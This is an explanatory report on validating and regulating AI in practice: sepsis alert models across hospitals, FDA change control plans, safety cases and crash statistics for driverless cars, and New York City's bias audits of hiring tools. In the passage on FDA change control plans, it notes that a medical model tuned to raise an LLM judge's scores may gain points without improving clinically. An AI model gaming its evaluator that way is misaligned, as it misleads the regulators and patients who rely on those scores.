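Sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alarms were correct, because the model's specificity there was 96 per cent. A buyer therefore needs more than the AUC. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, calls for reporting sensitivity and PPV at the alert thresholds hospitals would use.

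### Why the same model performs differently

Sepsis is harder to predict in some patients than in others. Wong and colleagues found that the model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large specialist hospitals. People who develop sepsis after days on a ward often have several other illnesses that can look like it. Similar differences exist within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95 per cent of the clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38 per cent were in intensive care. Blood lactate was the only variable consistently associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

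Hospitals also differ in what they code, how soon they run a blood count and how they define the start of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the revised model's accuracy and warning time changed with the definition.

The measured accuracy of the alarm also depends on how researchers treat the timing of its predictions. They can count each patient once and check whether the alarm ever went off before sepsis began, or count every score and check whether sepsis followed soon afterwards. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of the revised model at Tufts, reports an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5 per cent per patient and 4 per cent per prediction.

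The per-patient figure suits a hospital that wants a watchlist, but the per-prediction figure is more relevant to a nurse who has to decide whether to act now. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Long stays make false alarms more likely because each new score is another chance for one. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

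Staff response is the hardest factor to separate out because it can change the data used to judge the alarm. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alarm can prompt a doctor to do both, and the alarm then counts as a correct prediction. If nobody suspects or treats a patient's sepsis, it does not count as a missed case. The researchers were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, and that it replaced an existing alarm without other changes to the staff's routine. Their study was not designed to show whether the alarm saves lives.

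*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes a "portability trap", the mistake of assuming that an algorithm designed for one social setting will work as intended in another. The paper is about fairness, but its argument applies here too. It traces the mistake to programmers' usually helpful habit of removing the details of a problem so that others can reuse the code. Those details include who the people are, the institution's goals and how staff act on a result, and they can determine whether the system does good or harm.

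The sepsis alarm shows that the trap can affect familiar uses as well as new ones. Hospitals used the alarm for exactly the task its developer intended, and it still performed very differently. The revised version shows that developers can partly escape the trap by retraining the model at each site, but then there is no longer one model to certify.

### When the model or the hospital changes

A hospital also changes over time. It may open a cancer ward, buy a new blood analyser or ask nurses to record temperatures differently. These changes can shift the model's accuracy even though nobody has altered the model, a problem known as drift.

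A locked model such as AIM-NASH is easy to test, but it can't adjust to changes in the hospital. An adaptive model can adjust by learning from new data, but it can also learn misleading patterns. For example, if staff treat patients with high scores early and most recover, retraining on those records could teach the model that such patients are at low risk. Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution to drift caused by changes in doctors' behaviour.

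The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A manufacturer that makes a significant change normally has to apply again. According to Healthcare Dive, all AI devices on the market in December 2024 were locked.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it first proposed in 2019 and Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make when it first applies for authorisation. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The EMA, by contrast, had no procedure for amending its qualification of AIM-NASH.

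The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts of such a plan, which the FDA kept in the current version (August 2025). One of the guidance's hypothetical examples resembles the sepsis alarm. An intensive care device monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

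1. **The description of modifications** states what will change and by how much. Here the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, while sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The manufacturer also has to say how often it will make updates, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether all hospitals will get the same version.
2. **The modification protocol** states how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It has to keep the test data away from the developers and fix the pass mark in advance. If the new version fails for a reason connected with the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.
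3. **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

Comparing each update with the original device guards against small losses adding up. Suppose the alarm originally catches 90 per cent of cases and the margin allows an update to lose up to two points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose two points and still pass, leaving the alarm at 80 per cent. The FDA asks manufacturers to test against both the original and the latest version.

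In the example, the retrained model meets its targets. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases it. In a variation, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan covered a device that detects instability, and it included no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission before it can advertise the ability.

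The FDA's other examples show where else it draws the line. A plan normally has to keep the device within its original intended use, so a new submission is necessary for:

- a new kind of input, such as a thermal camera for software that analyses skin lesions (a new smartphone is acceptable if its camera meets the specification in the plan);
- new users, such as patients who would use the skin software without a doctor;
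- a new function, such as finding collapsed lungs with software that checks the position of feeding tubes;
- patients outside the population for whom the FDA authorised the device;
- a planned change made by an unplanned method.

The last of these shows how literally the FDA reads a plan. In its example, a maker of ventilator software retrains the model as intended but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. Changes to the plan itself generally need one too. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can have seized.

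For a locked device, the FDA authorises only the product, but with a change control plan it also authorises a procedure for making later versions, which its staff will not examine individually before release. The guidance permits local changes, so two hospitals could have differently trained versions of one authorised device. In principle this suits a sepsis alarm very well, but it makes the quality of the procedure, and the manufacturer's honesty in following it, much more important. EU law makes a similar exception for changes planned in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the planning must be.

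The FDA is more cautious about devices that update themselves. It says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go and discuss the plans with the agency early.

Developers of generative AI increasingly use one language model as a "judge" to score another's answers, and may choose an update based on those scores. A 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says the FDA paper does not specify what evidence is needed for a change selected by a judge, and proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such change. That seems the least they should do, since a model trained to raise a judge's scores may do so without getting better at medicine.

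### Few devices have a plan

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, is one device that has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers retrained the device under the plan the FDA had authorised with the original version. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets on patients whose data had not been used to train it, and perform no worse than the old version in any subgroup.

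Such cases are still rare. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, at 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025.

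These figures cannot all be right if the researchers were counting the same kind of device, because 28 and 22 add up to more than 43. Inconsistencies in the FDA's records may explain part of the discrepancy. The radiology review found that the agency's database disagreed with its summaries of individual devices for 9 of the 34 devices it examined. By any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan, though the radiology figures suggest that plans are becoming more common.

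The reasons are unclear. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that there must be barriers nobody has yet identified. Some companies may prefer a locked product, or find it hard to predict in detail what they will want to change.

Hospitals can learn only part of what the existing plans contain. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the public documents covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates. In the radiology review, none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining.

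Information about the original tests is often worse. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared by the FDA up to 2023 and found that study locations were reported for only 18.4 per cent. The median number of sites for those devices was four. A hospital usually cannot tell from the reported information whether anyone has tested a device in a similar setting.

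### Who checks the alarm at a small hospital

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the model on its own patients before relying on it. The evidence for this is strong, since nobody could have predicted from Emory's results what would happen at Michigan. But the hospitals in their study were mostly large or part of large systems, with researchers on staff. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing their own validation.

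Small hospitals are held back partly by a lack of money and skilled staff, and partly by having too few sepsis cases to measure the alarm's sensitivity precisely. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 2 per cent would have 40 cases after a year. If the alarm caught 24 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 60 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent. Each health system in the 2026 study had more than 1,300 cases and could measure sensitivity to within about three percentage points. A small hospital may also have too few past cases to fine-tune the model well, and the study offers little guidance on using the model without fine-tuning because all four health systems fine-tuned it.

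Certifying the hospital is one possible substitute. The Joint Commission (2025), which sets standards for American healthcare organisations, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit founded by clinicians, to produce guidance and a voluntary certification. They published the guidance in September 2025 and launched the certification in June 2026. According to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), it covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. It does not certify AI products or particular uses of them.

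A certified hospital could therefore still be using Epic's original sepsis model. The certificate should mean that someone at the hospital is responsible for noticing how badly the model performs, a valuable safeguard that no product approval can provide. How valuable it is depends on whether assessors ask to see monitoring results, such as last month's false alarms, or accept a written commitment to monitor.

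The scheme is open to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural American hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*, the coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said that hospitals should be able to use the guidance "no matter their resource level". But Hooper Lundy & Bookman describe the accompanying playbooks as dealing with oversight committees, impact assessments and the supervision of suppliers. At a hospital with a handful of managers, this work could take time that someone might have spent checking the alarm.

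Small hospitals would probably gain more from sharing the work. The four health systems in the 2026 study each ran the same analysis on their own records and combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of rural hospitals could do the same, with a university or the supplier providing the analysis. The combined result would hide differences between the hospitals in the group, but they would resemble one another much more than they resemble Michigan or Emory. Each hospital could then run the alarm silently for a few weeks before switching it on, to see how often it would sound and whether the night staff could respond.

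## Driverless cars and the safety case

Developers of driverless cars declare in advance where and when a car may drive itself. These conditions are the car's operational design domain. Declaring them is meant to avoid finding out only later that the car works badly where it is used, as a hospital may find with a sepsis alarm that works badly on its patients. The developers then write a safety case, a structured argument that sets out their reasons for thinking the car safe enough within that domain.

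### One company's domain

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to a Californian regulator, includes the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The table compares that domain with two others from a list by the California DMV (2025).

| | Waymo | Nuro | Mercedes-Benz |
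|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California | Two counties south of San Francisco | Freeways and highways around four cities, and two interstates |
| Speed | All speed limits | 25 to 35 mph | Up to 40 mph |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice on the road | Fair weather, light rain, light to moderate fog | No snowstorms, floods, or heavy fog, smoke or dust |
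| Time | Day and night | Day and night | Daytime |

Nobody can test a car in every situation it might ever meet, so the question "Is this car safe?" has no useful answer. "Is it safe enough on Californian freeways, by day, at up to 40 mph?" might have one. The domain shows engineers which situations to test and shows everyone else which claims the company is not making. Mercedes-Benz can largely ignore pedestrian crossings, for example. (A general-purpose chatbot has no such map.)

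Waymo's domain excludes little besides snow, ice and unmapped places, and it covers every road type from freeways to driveways. The question of whether its cars are safe is still limited to certain conditions, but these include school runs, street parades and power cuts, which the domain's definition doesn't list. Waymo can tighten the limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for instance in bad weather. A car that meets conditions outside its limits should reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe.

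Companies have no agreed way to write a domain down. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people, mostly from carmakers and their suppliers. All accepted the standard definition from the engineering body SAE International but said there was no standard format. One described working from the intended uses to the domain, while another started with a domain and adjusted it and the uses until they matched. Interviewees also said that people do not always label their assumptions about the context as assumptions. This is risky in an industry where one company builds the camera system and another builds the car.

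One remedy is to work backwards from a possible accident, as *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does for a car that parks itself. The paper starts with the danger of hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object and traces the events that could lead to it, such as failing to see the person or braking too late. Each event depends on measurable conditions, including light, fog, rain and speed, which become the dimensions of the domain. A program then adjusts the limits using results from simulated drives.

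A person still needs to review the adjusted limits. Under one published rule, a car travelling faster than about 44 km/h is outside the domain. Under another, in otherwise similar conditions, a car travelling faster than about 57 km/h is inside it unless the rain is very heavy.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts often leave domains incomplete because they cannot foresee how conditions interact. Its method builds the domain from recorded data. Each recorded set of conditions becomes an anchor point, and new conditions count as inside the domain if they are close enough to the anchors. This handles interactions well, but only among the conditions that somebody chose to record. If the data has no column for school buses, the domain will not take them into account.

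### How a safety case works

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence plus a clear, defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Nuclear power and air traffic control used safety cases long before driverless cars existed.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver". The context defines where the claim applies, which for a car includes its operational design domain. The argument breaks the claim into smaller and smaller ones until a test result, a calculation or an inspection can support each of them. Engineers often draw this structure as a tree, using a standard notation with different shapes for claims, evidence, context and assumptions.

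Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that older machine-safety standards work rather like checklists. An engineer rates how dangerous a failure would be and looks up the required precautions in a table. At the most demanding level, a safety function may fail no more than about once in 10,000 uses. Image-recognition models typically make a mistake between once in ten and once in 1,000 uses, even after developers have taken the usual precautions. No existing table covers this gap, so a company has to argue that the rest of the vehicle makes up for the model's mistakes.

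The argument also makes assumptions explicit. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. It works only if the workers' body heat shows through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear.

Safety engineers call a reason the argument might fail a "defeater". Some defeaters contradict a claim, as when a car hits a dummy in a test. Others discredit the evidence, as when the developers trained the model on the images they later used to test it. Defeaters are hardest to spot when the claim and the evidence both look sound but the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, every test result may be correct, but all the tests took place on dry days. A company writing its own safety case naturally looks for support, so an outside assessor is most useful when looking for defeaters.

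### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for writing the part of a safety case that deals with machine learning, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method has six stages and runs alongside the model's development. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that it produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

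In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues at York and the engineering company Bosch applied an earlier form of the method to a small example, a pedestrian crossing. Their top claim is that the car will stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The claim covers driving in daylight on UK roads, in varying weather, at up to 60 km/h, and they assume that people cross only at the crossing.

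The car has a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, and a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian. From the top claim the researchers derived requirements for the network:

- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the network must identify everyone on it or within a metre of it.
- It may miss a person in no more than one picture in five.
- It must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

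The 50 metres comes from a braking calculation. The researchers assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h every second, and conclude that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. It would need only about 25, because it would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h. The 50 metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The mistake adds a safety margin, since the extra distance gives the car another second and a half to react. It is easy to find because the researchers wrote down their reasoning.

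The table applies the six AMLAS stages to this crossing, with one possible defeater for each.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The description of the network's task and surroundings is right | Domain, vehicle design, hazard analysis | People also step out between crossings |
| 2. Requirements | A network that meets the requirements lets the car stop in time | Braking calculation | The network misses the same person many times in a row |
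| 3. Data | The images represent UK crossings | Records of crossing types, weather, distances and partly hidden people | The images come from other countries |
| 4. Learning | The training produced a suitable model | Training records, comparisons with other models | The model relies on the background rather than the person |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on new images | Test results for each condition | The test set has hardly any wheelchair users |
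| 6. Deployment | The model still works inside the car | Trials in the finished vehicle | Dirt covers the lens |

The defeater in the second row arises from the wording of the requirement, which limits misses to one picture in five over "a sequence of images" without stating the sequence's length. Over ten seconds, the network could miss a person for two seconds without a break and still meet the requirement, and the car would travel 33 metres in that time. A safer requirement would also limit consecutive misses.

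The defeater in the third row applies to the researchers' own demonstration. They used JAAD, a public collection of driving videos that is weak evidence about British crossings because it was filmed mainly in North America and Eastern Europe. This matters little in a paper that illustrates a method, but a company making the same claim about real cars would need British images.

If the model fails on wet roads in stage 5, its developers return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more pictures of rain, and repeat the stages that follow. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, not for large language models. It also covers only the machine-learning component, and a car that detects every pedestrian can still hit one if its brakes fail.

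UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, covers the whole vehicle and how the company runs it. It requires a safety case and lists the subjects the case must address. For the crossing, these would include worn brakes, dirty sensors, unpredictable pedestrians and what the car should do after a collision. A company can argue that an item doesn't apply, but it can't just leave it out. The standard is better at exposing gaps in an argument than at settling how safe a car must be, because it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test. Companies have to choose and justify their own safety targets, then keep checking after release whether the claims in the safety case still hold.

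### What test miles can prove

Testing driverless cars by letting them drive and counting deaths takes a very long time. If deaths occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that a driverless car does better, a company would need to drive it about 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the 275 million figure well known in 2016.

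California requires much less. The DMV requires most applicants for a deployment permit to certify at least 50,000 miles of testing on public roads in the intended domain. If a car had no crashes in that distance, its true rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles. Human drivers have about four crashes per million miles of the kind people would normally report to the police. So this much testing can reveal an obviously bad system but cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

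By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo was hardly to blame, but the crash still counts because the national death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

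The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which means the same car in the same domain. Waymo's total combines many versions of the software and five metropolitan areas, with the most miles, 92 million, coming from Phoenix. At five million miles a week, Waymo would have to leave one version unchanged for over a year to reach 275 million. Waymo defends the pooling by arguing that smaller samples would be less informative and that researchers routinely pool data on different manufacturers' emergency brakes. That is a good defence of using the total to assess whether the service has reduced crashes so far. It doesn't establish that next week's software will be safe, and Waymo relies on its safety case for that.

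Less serious crashes are more common, so they can provide useful evidence sooner. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

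| Difference from human drivers | Waymo's own figures | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | −95% | Not given |
| Crashes with any injury | −82% | −81% |
| All crashes people would report | Not given | −68% |
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |

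The city figures cover injury crashes in Waymo's column and all reportable crashes in the IIHS column. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates behind the IIHS result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The two sources agree closely on injuries, which is reassuring because they used different methods. Waymo's figure implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could not plausibly explain so large a difference.

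The sources differ most in San Francisco, apart from Austin, where the IIHS sample was small. One reason may be that Waymo's cars avoid injuries better than they avoid minor damage. Another is the choice of human drivers to compare them with. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be crowded and dangerous, and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. The resulting benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix. The adjustments are reasonable, but they make a large difference to the result.

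The IIHS could make its comparison only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. American companies have to report crashes but not miles, and the other companies in the study had not published their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, although its operating domain in California includes them.

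### Two failures

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and so tried to get out of traffic.

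The hazard list was probably at fault, not the domain, because Cruise had permission to drive on San Francisco's streets at night. Cruise either hadn't considered a person trapped under the car or had no reliable way of detecting one. Its software treated pulling over as a way to reduce risk, but this time it caused further injury. The simple defeater "somebody may be under the car" should have led the engineers to require a check before the car moved again.

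Cruise also did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging, and the California DMV suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. A safety case that depends on learning from accidents cannot work if the company conceals what happened.

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that were letting children on or off with their red lights flashing. American drivers generally have to stop for such buses. In December Waymo issued a recall, which for driverless cars can simply mean a software update. The school district in Austin said that violations had continued after an earlier update meant to prevent them.

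Here too the cars were inside their domain, on ordinary city streets. The hazard was well known, since learner drivers have to know the rule. Waymo also says it identifies the traffic laws in each area and builds them into its system. The fault was therefore most likely in the evidence. Waymo's tests had not shown how the cars would behave around enough real buses, and its checks on the first update were also inadequate.

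Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed the problem, because they do not include cars that illegally pass a bus without hitting anyone. Counting encounters with buses would have worked much better than counting miles. By the same rule of 3/*n*, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that its cars fail at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. It could stage many of these on a test track or in simulation, but it would then have to show that the staged buses resemble real ones. An update might change the behaviour, so the company should restart the count after each relevant change.

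### Who checks the safety case

Waymo still does much of the checking itself, testing each new version of its software against its own release criteria. An outside auditor has also reviewed its remote assistance programme, in which staff advise a car when its software cannot choose an action with confidence. Waymo says the auditor found the programme in line with industry best practice. The audit covered only that programme, so it does not show that the driving software is safe. Groves and colleagues use a stricter definition of a third party, under which an auditor contracted by the company would count as a second party.

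In California, two state agencies oversee driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can use public roads, and must be satisfied that they do not pose an unreasonable risk. It must also give its approval before a company expands the area where its cars operate. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers.

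Some problems are not clearly the responsibility of either the CPUC or the DMV. When Waymo applied to expand to San Diego, the city's transit authority protested that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest as outside the scope of the review and referred road safety questions to the DMV. CPUC staff also asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and approved the expansion in August after receiving its answer. The transit authority's objection deserves attention in any safety case, because stopping may be safe for one car but hazardous when dozens stop at once on a trolley line.

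California tightened its rules while Waymo's application was pending. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a comprehensive update in April. An earlier DMV draft would have required manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the declared domain. A commentator in The Mercury News (2026) says the DMV requires each company to have a safety case.

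Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government a larger role. Ministers must authorise a self-driving vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and the safety principles they set must aim for at least the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. An authorised company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, which addresses the sort of conduct Cruise admitted to. It also lets government inspectors investigate incidents. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and to pilot taxi and bus services before then.

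The United Nations body that sets vehicle rules for many countries has been working on a general regulation for automated driving. A working party completed the draft in January 2026 and submitted it for a June vote. New UN vehicle regulations usually take effect at least six months after adoption, so even if this one is adopted in June, manufacturers could not use it before early 2027. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to submit a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management, put the vehicle through tests and report on its performance in service. In countries that apply the regulation, a public authority or its appointed technical service would assess the safety case before the vehicle went on sale. The United States does not belong to the agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

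## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began applying it in July 2023 to employers that use software to choose staff. An independent auditor calculates how often the software favours applicants of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and the employer publishes the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls Local Law 144 the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The auditor certifies only the statistics, and the law leaves their interpretation to others. This is a much smaller demand than the one on the developer of a driverless car, who has to argue that the whole car is safe enough in stated conditions.

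### What the law requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains the term. The software must use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. A program that only transcribes interviews does not count. The employer must also give the output considerable weight, in one of three ways:

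- by relying on it alone;
- by giving it more weight than any other criterion;
- by using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The law might therefore cover only one of two employers that use identical software. The context of use determines whether an employer needs an audit, and each employer makes that judgement for itself.

An employer covered by the law cannot use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. Employers hire their own auditors, but an auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not be on the staff of the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool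 on them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if there is one, but the employer does not have to offer one.

### The impact ratio

The central statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview, the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.80. The auditor calculates ratios for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

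Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It does not adopt the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American regulators have long used, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under this law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and an applicant's lawyer might use the figure in a claim under them.

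Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In another of the city's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more advanced, the ratio would be 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, provided the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate. This exclusion is statistically reasonable, but Wright and colleagues found that the ratios left out were mostly those for Indigenous groups.

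### What pooling hides

Small employers may have too few applicants for a useful audit, so the rule lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool.

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.50 (women) |
| Employer 2 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 0.40 (men) |
| Pooled | 110 of 200 (55%) | 99 of 200 (49.5%) | 0.90 (women) |

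At employer 1, women advanced at half the rate of men. Only 20 women applied there, but chance is still very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The pooled ratio of 0.90 looks reassuring because the other 180 women applied to employer 2, where women did better than men. Both employers could publish the 0.90, and a woman applying to employer 1 could not know how the tool had treated women there.

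Pooling employers' data can also create a disparity that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer has 100 male and 20 female applicants and advances 80 per cent of each group, while another has 20 male and 100 female applicants and advances 20 per cent of each. Together they advance 84 of 120 men and 36 of 120 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.43.

An employer may rely on other employers' data only if it has never used the tool or has given the auditor data from its own use. The rule sets no minimum for the employer's share of the pooled data. Even a company with three years of its own data, enough for a separate audit, can publish a pooled result if it contributes that data.

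Test data is any data that does not come from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on it only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule does not define. The published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, which appeared in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share underlying results, possibly because the audits pooled data from several employers.

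Test data was less common (16 per cent of the reports), and some of it was very poor. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not show whether the hiring tool was biased.

### How many employers comply

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

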